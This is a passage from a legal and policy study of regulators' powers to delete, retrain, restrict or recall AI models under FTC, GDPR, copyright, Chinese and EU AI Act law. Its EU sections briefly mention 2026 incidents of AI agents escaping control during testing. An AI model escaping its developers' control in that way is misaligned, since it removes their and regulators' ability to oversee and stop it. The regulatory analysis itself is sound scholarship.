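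This gives the agency more power than its statute clearly provides. A small or bankrupt company has little reason to spend years in court over a model, so the FTC can obtain by agreement a remedy that a court might have refused. A leading AI developer would have strong reason to fight. Read literally, the "in whole or in part" wording would require a developer to delete a model worth billions of dollars because of one unlawful file among millions, though nobody has applied it to a model of that kind. The remedy is also slow. The FTC settled with Rite Aid more than three years after the chain stopped using the system.

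Since 2025, the FTC has become more reluctant to burden AI companies. In December 2025, it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The order had banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generates customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce fake ones. The FTC found that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first step under the AI Action Plan, a White House policy of July 2025. Under the plan, the FTC was to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

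Setting aside the Rytr order does not affect the four deletion orders, because the Rytr order did not require the deletion of a model. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes from this that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair. The Rite Aid complaint might still pass that test, because it involved shoppers who were wrongly accused. Cases like Everalbum's are less affected, because they rest on a false promise.

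According to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025), the FTC's two sitting members made the decision, on a commission that normally has five. President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members that March. Rytr consented, so nobody in the proceeding had an interest in defending the order.

### Italy's measures against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European privacy regulators have clearer powers and don't need the company's agreement. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulates the "processing" of personal data. Processing means nearly anything done with the data, including collecting, storing and using it. Under Article 58(2), a national regulator can order a company to erase data or bring its processing into line with the law, and can limit or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. The company can challenge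 the decision in a national court. The powers to restrict or recall a model under the EU's AI Act are separate.

On 30 March 2023, the Italian regulator, the Garante, used its power to limit data processing to restrict ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that OpenAI didn't check users' ages. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and his colleagues later ratified it. The order concerned the data of people in Italy and did not mention deleting the model. But OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT there without processing such data, so it closed the service to Italian users.

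ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April after making enough of them. OpenAI had published more information about how it used data, created a form people could use to object to training on their data, and added an age check. It did not have to retrain any model. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements about people but would let those people request erasure.

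The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then, three years had passed since the order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy, and no ruling could have restored the four weeks of access that users there had lost.

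OpenAI has set up a European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator takes the lead in overseeing the company's GDPR compliance across the EU. Other national regulators can still act alone in an emergency, but only within their own territory and for no more than three months.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no such headquarters in the EU, so the Garante could deal with it directly. On 28 January 2025 the Garante announced that it had asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it used the data for training. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, again under its power to limit processing. The Garante appears never to have lifted the order.

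The difference in length has more to do with the two companies than with the law. OpenAI wanted the Italian market and negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the regulator had authority over it. The order against DeepSeek was also easier to get around. Its app had disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the company had published the weights of its main model, so anyone in Italy could still download them or use the model through another provider.

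### When European regulators may order a model erased

Both Italian orders stopped a service but did not affect the model itself. The Irish regulator sought guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The Board's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, considered whether those regulators could go further.

Much depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The Board rejected, as a general rule, developers' argument that a model consists only of numbers and so contains no personal data, because people can sometimes extract training data from a model. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The regulator must judge this case by case, and the developer must supply evidence.

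If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not make later use unlawful. If personal data remain in the model, the earlier violation may make its use unlawful too. A company that takes over another developer's model should appropriately check whether that developer trained it lawfully.

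The Board lists possible responses to unlawful training, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider what the developer can do to repair the violation, such as retraining. Retraining is thus a way to avoid a harsher order, whereas Chinese rules on generative AI require it.

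This test is more careful than the FTC's "in whole or in part". A regulator that follows it would have to explain why only deletion would be enough, and a court could check the explanation. The drawback is that the developer knows far more than the regulator about what is possible, and has an incentive to claim that partial erasure works.

### Destruction as a copyright remedy

Copyright law has provided for destruction for much longer than privacy law has. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court may impound suspect copies during a lawsuit. In its final judgment, it may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. The statute's examples include printing plates, moulds and film negatives.

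A copyright owner who wants a model destroyed must therefore show that the model is itself an infringing copy, or that it is something like a printing plate. The argument is most plausible if the model can reproduce long passages of a book almost word for word, and much weaker if it has only learned facts and style. Even if the owner succeeds, the judge may decide that damages are enough and decline to order destruction. *The New York Times* asked for destruction when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, but no US court is known to have ordered it for a trained model.

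European courts have disagreed about whether a model is a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which the models could reproduce, and prohibited the company from storing the lyrics in them. That same month, the High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The courts applied different laws to different models, so both may be right. An order like the Munich one does not mention destruction, but it would be hard to obey without retraining or withdrawing the model.

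The lawsuit that a group of authors brought against Anthropic shows why it matters whether a copyright claim targets the training itself or how the company obtained the books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The defence did not cover the more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and the judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025.

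Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it doesn't have to delete or retrain any model. This follows from the ruling, which found the violation in how Anthropic obtained and kept the books. Deleting the files doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Under the FTC's reasoning in Everalbum, a consumer-protection case, the unlawful acquisition would have been enough to require deleting the model too.

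### A worked example: 200,000 patient records

Suppose a supplier sells a developer 200,000 patient records without the right to do so. The developer mixes them with a vast amount of other text and trains a general-purpose model, spending $100 million on computing. It releases the model but runs it only on its own servers. A regulator then discovers the records.

| Remedy | Cost | Certainty of removal | How to verify it |
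|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | The $100 million investment, and lost business until a replacement is ready | Complete, if every copy and derivative is gone | A sworn statement and an inspection of known storage, though a hidden copy is very hard to find |
| Retrain without the records | Up to another $100 million | High, if the developer finds every duplicate in its data | An inspection of the new training data and logs, and a check that the new model is the one in use |
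| Filter the outputs | Small | None, because the model keeps what it learned | Test questions to the service, though a failed attempt to extract a record doesn't prove that nobody can |

The cost of retraining depends on when the developer began training on the records. If they were used only in the last fifth of the run, the developer could go back to a copy of the model saved before then and repeat that fifth for about $20 million. Derivatives of the old model are a harder problem. If the developer used it to write training examples for the new model, those examples may contain some of the patients' details.

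Training the existing model further to remove information, known as machine unlearning, costs less than retraining from scratch, but it may only hide the information. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the weights, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. A regulator that accepts unlearning should at least test the model in compressed form too.

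A filter can be working within days, but the developer has to keep the patient records, or coded fingerprints of them, to compare with the outputs. Fingerprints catch exact copies but can miss a paraphrase. Filters also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

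A regulator has to trust the developer to some extent, whichever remedy it chooses. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's sister company had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the harvested data, but Phillips found that others still had the data or models based on it. The FTC later promised to publish Everalbum's report on its own compliance, with trade secrets removed, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Publication lets a former employee or customer spot a false claim, but outsiders still can't search the company's servers.

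In this example, the regulator should probably order a filter immediately and set a deadline for retraining. Patients would get some protection within days, and the developer's other customers wouldn't lose a service over a tiny share of its data. Deletion makes more sense if the model learned mostly from unlawful data, as with a face-recognition system trained on one app's photos, or if the developer has already lied about compliance.

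## China's licensing of generative AI and its duty to retrain

In China, a company needs official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, and it must correct the model if the model produces unlawful content. American and European regulators usually step in after they find that a developer has broken the law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the Chinese system. In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August.

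### How a service gets permission

The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules would have required every provider serving the public to apply for a security assessment. According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 17 of the final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase comes from older internet rules and roughly means services through which people can spread opinions or organise. It is vague enough that the provider of any general-purpose chatbot should expect to need approval.

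The Measures call the procedure a filing, a word that in Chinese administrative law normally means handing over information. In practice it works as a licence, because the provider can't lawfully launch until the CAC accepts the filing. The label may still matter, because China's Administrative Licensing Law entitles a rejected licence applicant to written reasons and notice of how to appeal, and a company whose filing stalls can't count on either.

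The company first assesses its own service or pays a specialist to do it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets requirements for the training data, the model and its safeguards, and an annex describes how to check them. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials have an easy reason to turn down a company that ignores it.

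Much of the assessment consists of asking the model questions. Under a 2024 version of the standard, the test bank had to contain at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The questions covered more than thirty risks. CSET noted that some of these risks are familiar everywhere, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, while others concern how the model answers questions about China's political system and history.

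Two further sets of questions tested refusals. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer included some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer couldn't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The model had to give acceptable answers, which is hard to achieve with a filter alone.

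The company submits its assessment to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there check the documents and test the model, then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. The Measures set no deadline for these steps. A company whose app merely calls a model with an existing filing only has to register with the local office. Both kinds of service must show users the model's name and its filing number.

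By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the central filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 central filings at the end of 2025, so central filings grew by about two-thirds in ten months. The administration's notice doesn't include how many applications failed or how many companies gave up, so the growth shows that approval is common but not how hard it is to get.

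### The duty to stop and correct

The duty to retrain is in Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). In the English text published by AGORA, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem through measures "such as model optimization training", meaning further training of the existing model, and report to the authorities.

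The words "such as" leave the provider some choice, so it may be able to use a filter instead of retraining. The April 2023 draft was stricter, because it required the provider to filter the content and also, within three months, to use further training or similar means to prevent the same kind of content from recurring. The final text dropped the deadline.

A provider has to act as soon as it discovers the content, without waiting for an order. If it doesn't, Article 21 allows regulators to punish it under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline, which can include changing the model. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

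Illegal content is a broad category. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It prohibits obscenity and incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred, as well as content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

Article 19 gives inspectors the right to ask where the training data came from, how staff labelled them and how the algorithms work. American testers mostly depend on the developer's consent to get such information. The CAC has fewer options against a foreign service, since the company may have no staff or servers in China. Under Article 20, the CAC tells other authorities to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking access.

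### Companion chatbots and the closures of July 2026

Since 15 July 2026, companion chatbots have needed a further assessment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the new rules apply to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Customer-service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

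The provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial office before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it.

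The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a negligible sum for ByteDance or Alibaba. The regulators' power to make a provider stop its service is a much greater threat to both companies.

In early July, ByteDance told users of Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, that the chatbot's agent feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba announced that Qwen's human-like agents and user-created agents would close on 10 July, and its other agent functions on 15 July. Qwen's users would also lose access to their earlier conversations with the agents. Tencent had made a similar change to Yuanbao in June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes how people had used these features to turn a general chatbot into a named assistant, tutor, role-playing character or companion.

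The rules don't prohibit companions for adults, and ByteDance attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao sent its users to a separate companion app. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry commentator who said the two companies may also have wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Given the timing, the rules were likely the main reason, but probably not the only one.

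The closures went further than the rules required, since the rules mostly exempt tutors and work assistants. Removing everything was presumably easier than checking each user-made character. No authority publicly ordered the closures, so users had no official decision to challenge.

### What is known about enforcement

The CAC does much of its enforcement in campaigns. One that began in April 2026 targeted models without a filing, weak safeguards, manipulated training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed nine open-source datasets, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua also reports that the Beijing office had a number of AI apps taken down, and that Huawei's app store now checks whether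 generative AI services have a filing. It doesn't say how many of the 14,000 products went offline and how many only had to be corrected.

In Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, the local office reviewed training data and how well models screened content, then organised corrections. Companies had to improve their systems' ability to judge meaning and frequently repeat earlier tests to catch relapses. This comes close to a public example of officials ordering a retraining, but Xinhua doesn't name the companies or say whether anyone changed a model's weights.

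Some cases become public with names. In April 2026 the CAC announced measures against three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the character-chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng, for not properly labelling AI-generated content. Officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026), which doesn't mention a suspension. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that local penalties in 2025 mostly concerned content and missing filings. In one case it describes, the Shanghai office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app, after its virtual characters produced vulgar content. Smaller operators have faced harsher penalties. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generator for fifteen days over prohibited content.

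Such announcements are usually short and omit the evidence, so an outsider can't tell whether the penalty was justified. The Measures don't give providers a right of appeal. General Chinese law allows a company to request an official review of a penalty or to sue, but it would be suing the agency that has to approve its next product. A court might also decide that it can't review a summons or an informal instruction.

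A challenge is harder still because the CAC doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission. The 2026 campaign ran under the CAC's Party name. Chinese courts are under the Party's leadership and don't review its decisions. No leading AI developer appears to have publicly contested a refusal or suspension in court.

### The system as a safety regime

The system's main attraction is that it is clear who is in charge. Suppose a popular chatbot starts encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. The CAC already knows who runs it and has reviewed its assessment, and it can order a correction or suspend the service. It doesn't need to search for an old statute that applies, as an American official might. The provider also has to act without waiting for an order.

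Many of the harms the CAC pursues, including emotional dependence, impersonation and the exploitation of minors, would worry regulators anywhere. The July closures came about three months after the CAC published the rules, which suggests that even the largest companies respond quickly.

It is harder to say whether the approvals prevent much harm. The count of 14,000 products measures only how much work officials did, and nobody has published a comparison of harm before and after. In a note to its translation of the current standard, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, CSET questioned how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

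The tests also focus on the content of a model's answers. A model could answer all 2,000 questions flawlessly and still be able to break into computer systems, the danger that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra.

### Control over political answers

The same approvals and corrections determine what a model may say about politics. In a note to its translation of an earlier draft of the standard, CSET concluded that the draft dealt with some cybersecurity concerns but was mainly about content the Party objects to. CSET's examples include criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, as well as pornography, bullying and defamation, which many governments restrict. CSET also found that a draft standard on training data defined safety to include censoring material that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

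The companion rules also prohibit "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its history that depart from the official one, and require training data to conform to socialist values. A 2025 guide to emergencies in generative AI, which Mondaq summarises, treats serious violations of those values as incidents comparable to large data leaks. A provider must report either immediately if, for instance, it affects more than 10,000 users.

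Some evidence suggests that the approval process shapes the models themselves. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it compared them with. This result fits what the approval tests reward, but CAISI is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, and its result can't separate the effect of the approval process from that of China's older censorship laws.

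Retraining is a particularly effective tool for political control because users are less likely to notice a fluent answer that follows the official view than a refusal. The law does not distinguish between correcting a dangerous answer about suicide and correcting an unwelcome one about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and a provider has no independent body to ask whether the second correction is proper. The duty to retrain therefore brings political control along with its safety benefits, whatever individual officials intend.

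### Models outside the rules

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, reads this as excluding research and internal applications. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures. Incidents like those that led to OpenAI's pauses would probably fall outside the Measures too.

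Rules on ethical review from March 2026 do apply to some research. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and certain high-risk projects also need expert review. This process is a check on whether a project should go ahead, and it doesn't give anyone a quick way to stop a training run that has gone wrong.

The Measures don't mention published weights either. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model in China needs approval for the service, but someone who runs the model privately or abroad does not. Any political training the model received stays in the weights, though anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train it away. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored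 in China. The CAC can block such a version in China but not abroad.

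## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall AI models

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can require a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market, even if the company is American or Chinese. Legislators wrote these powers specifically for AI and set out the steps for using them, whereas Italy's privacy regulator relied on a general law when it stopped ChatGPT in 2023.

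The Act dates from 2024, but the Commission's powers over models took effect only on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and changed who enforces parts of it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current articles.

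The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Some models count as posing a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the providers of these models must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Providers that publish the weights still have these extra duties.

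### From an alert to a recall

Suppose a company releases a model of this kind in Europe, and outside researchers find that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's network. The researchers might take their findings to the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can open a case without one. Companies that build products on the model can also complain, and national authorities can ask the Commission to step in.

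The Commission would probably start by requesting information. Article 91 lets it ask for the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. It has to state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, but it doesn't need to suspect a violation. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to answer or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

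If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto. The provider must give access to the model, and possibly to its source code. The law firm CMS noted that the draft detailed rules also covered the model's weights and the computers that host it. The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

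Before any of these requests, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The dialogue is optional and has no deadline. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Many EU competition cases end this way, and AI cases probably will too, because it lets the provider avoid a ban and the Commission avoid a lawsuit.

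If there is no agreement, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also ask for measures to mitigate a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The article doesn't list retraining, but "mitigation measures" is broad enough to include it. A provider would presumably offer to add a filter before offering to retrain the model.

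Article 93 does not require the Commission to make a specific finding before it demands that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The measure must still be "necessary and appropriate", but read literally, the article requires less proof for a recall than for a filter. A court is unlikely to accept that lower standard in an ordinary case, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

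The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, so it is also unclear what recalling a model involves. A provider of a hosted model could presumably comply with either measure by cutting off its customers in the EU. It could keep the weights and continue serving the rest of the world, since the Act regulates the EU market. Neither measure would affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

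### If the provider refuses

Requests under Article 93 are orders in practice, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores them. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply.

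A company might still prefer the fine. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in Europe, leaving the market for a year could cost it far more than a fine of 3%. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which add up until a company complies, but only in a sentence about how to set the amount. Nothing else in the article provides for them, so it is doubtful that the Commission could impose them on a model provider. The Commission also can't switch off a hosted model itself and would have to rely on the provider to do it. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, because their business customers can't easily keep using a product that a regulator has ordered off the market.

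A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and can therefore cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges have less freedom with an order to withdraw a model. The provider can ask them to annul the order under the EU's general rules, and they would check the Commission's facts, reasoning and procedure. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually allow the Commission some discretion unless it has made an obvious error.

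An action for annulment doesn't suspend the order. The provider has to ask separately for a suspension and show that its case is plausible on its face, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large provider could therefore be out of the European market until the case ends, which usually takes well over a year.

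### National authorities and AI systems

The procedure for AI systems comes from EU product-safety law and resembles the one for a dangerous toy or machine. Each member state has one or more market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in its territory. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system violates the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or by an earlier deadline if the law on that type of product sets one.

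If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too.

If another country objects to the measure, or if the Commission thinks it violates EU law, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide under Article 81 whether the measure was justified. If the Commission approves it, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as some forms of social scoring, the periods are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

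Suppose the Dutch authority bans a program that claims to read employees' emotions from their faces, a use the Act prohibits in most workplaces, and Ireland objects. The ban applies in the Netherlands from the start, but people elsewhere in the EU may have to wait two months for the Commission's decision. A national authority can therefore act early without deciding for the whole EU.

Article 82 also lets an authority require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a lift. Until then, national authorities can mainly enforce the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they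 are talking to a machine.

### The duty to build in a stop

Article 14 gives technical control to the people who use a high-risk system. The provider must design the system so that a person can oversee it and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because cutting the power to a machine or a traffic-control system might cause an accident.

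Other articles require businesses and providers to use this control without waiting for an official order. A business that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. A provider that finds its system violates the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

These duties are among the postponed rules, so they don't bind anyone yet. They also don't cover general-purpose models as such. Article 14 may not require a company that builds an agent for office work to give it a stop button, even if the agent runs on one of the world's most capable models. The model's provider would have to address the danger through its duties on systemic risk, which don't specify a method.

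### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The AI Office carries out the Commission's work on AI. The original Act already let it supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The Omnibus gives the Office exclusive authority over such systems and extends this to cases where two companies in the same group developed the system and the model. It also gives the Office exclusive authority over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X.

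| Model or system | Who can order it off the market |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission |
| A chatbot from the company that made the model | The AI Office |
| A chatbot built into a very large platform | The AI Office, whoever made the model |
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on another company's model | The national authority for the tool, the Commission for the model |
| AI in a medical device | The national authority |

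The Omnibus leaves some sensitive areas to national authorities even if one company made both the model and the system. These areas include critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that member states restricted the AI Office's role during the negotiations. The final text requires the AI Office to notify the national authority before restricting or recalling a system in that country. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months, but the national authority can't take over the case.

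Along with responsibility for these systems, the AI Office gained strong enforcement powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check only that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The AI Office can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company disobeys. An older product safety regulation also lets it order a company to destroy a system or make it inoperable.

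The Commission therefore has more ways to enforce an order against ChatGPT than against the underlying model. But it has fewer grounds for one, because an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk and is subject to few rules. If the danger is that the model can help with hacking, the Commission would probably have to use its weaker powers over models.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That may be when the requests became public, since Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, posted about them that weekend.

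According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks. On this account, most of the thirty companies often mentioned in news reports about the summer's security incidents had to answer questions about copyright. The Commission hasn't named the recipients or said how many got the questions about safety.

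The letters were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office sends a simple request about a system, the company may decline to answer. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't include that option, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. A provider that declined to answer because of the title would risk a fine.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was the first time it had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

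A month later, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48, and Virkkunen said it had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. No formal proceeding, fine or measure against a provider appears to have become public by early December.

The Commission's powers are weakest while companies are testing their models, which is when the summer's incidents happened. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase means planned trials of a product and hardly fits an agent that has escaped. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Both statements make sense for a new version of a model already on sale, whose provider has continuing duties.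 But if a company has never released the model, the Commission has nothing to withdraw, and no article clearly lets it stop the training.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Whether it could act in an emergency

A case that goes through an alert, an evaluation and a dialogue could easily take months, which would be too slow if a model were already helping criminals attack hospitals. But the Act allows the Commission to skip the alert and the dialogue, and on a literal reading of Article 93, the Commission can also request a withdrawal without an evaluation.

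The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. This right comes from the regulation on product safety, which Article 94 applies to models. In urgent cases, the Commission may act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. In principle, it could request a withdrawal within two days of learning of a danger.

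This reading is untested, and a cautious Commission lawyer might insist on at least a short evaluation. The Act also lacks an explicit power to order interim measures against models, although the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets both contain one. Unlike some US bills, it doesn't provide for a separate emergency order either. If the provider ignored the request, the Commission could only start fining proceedings. The speed of the response would therefore depend mostly on the provider's cooperation, and the hospital attacks might continue while the two sides argued.

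National authorities have a clearer basis for acting quickly against AI systems. The 15 working days in Article 79 are a maximum, so an authority can set a much shorter deadline. The product safety regulation also requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it poses a serious risk that they can't otherwise remove. But these powers don't cover the model itself, so an authority that shut down one dangerous product would have to leave the model's supply to other customers to the Commission.

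### A political body as regulator

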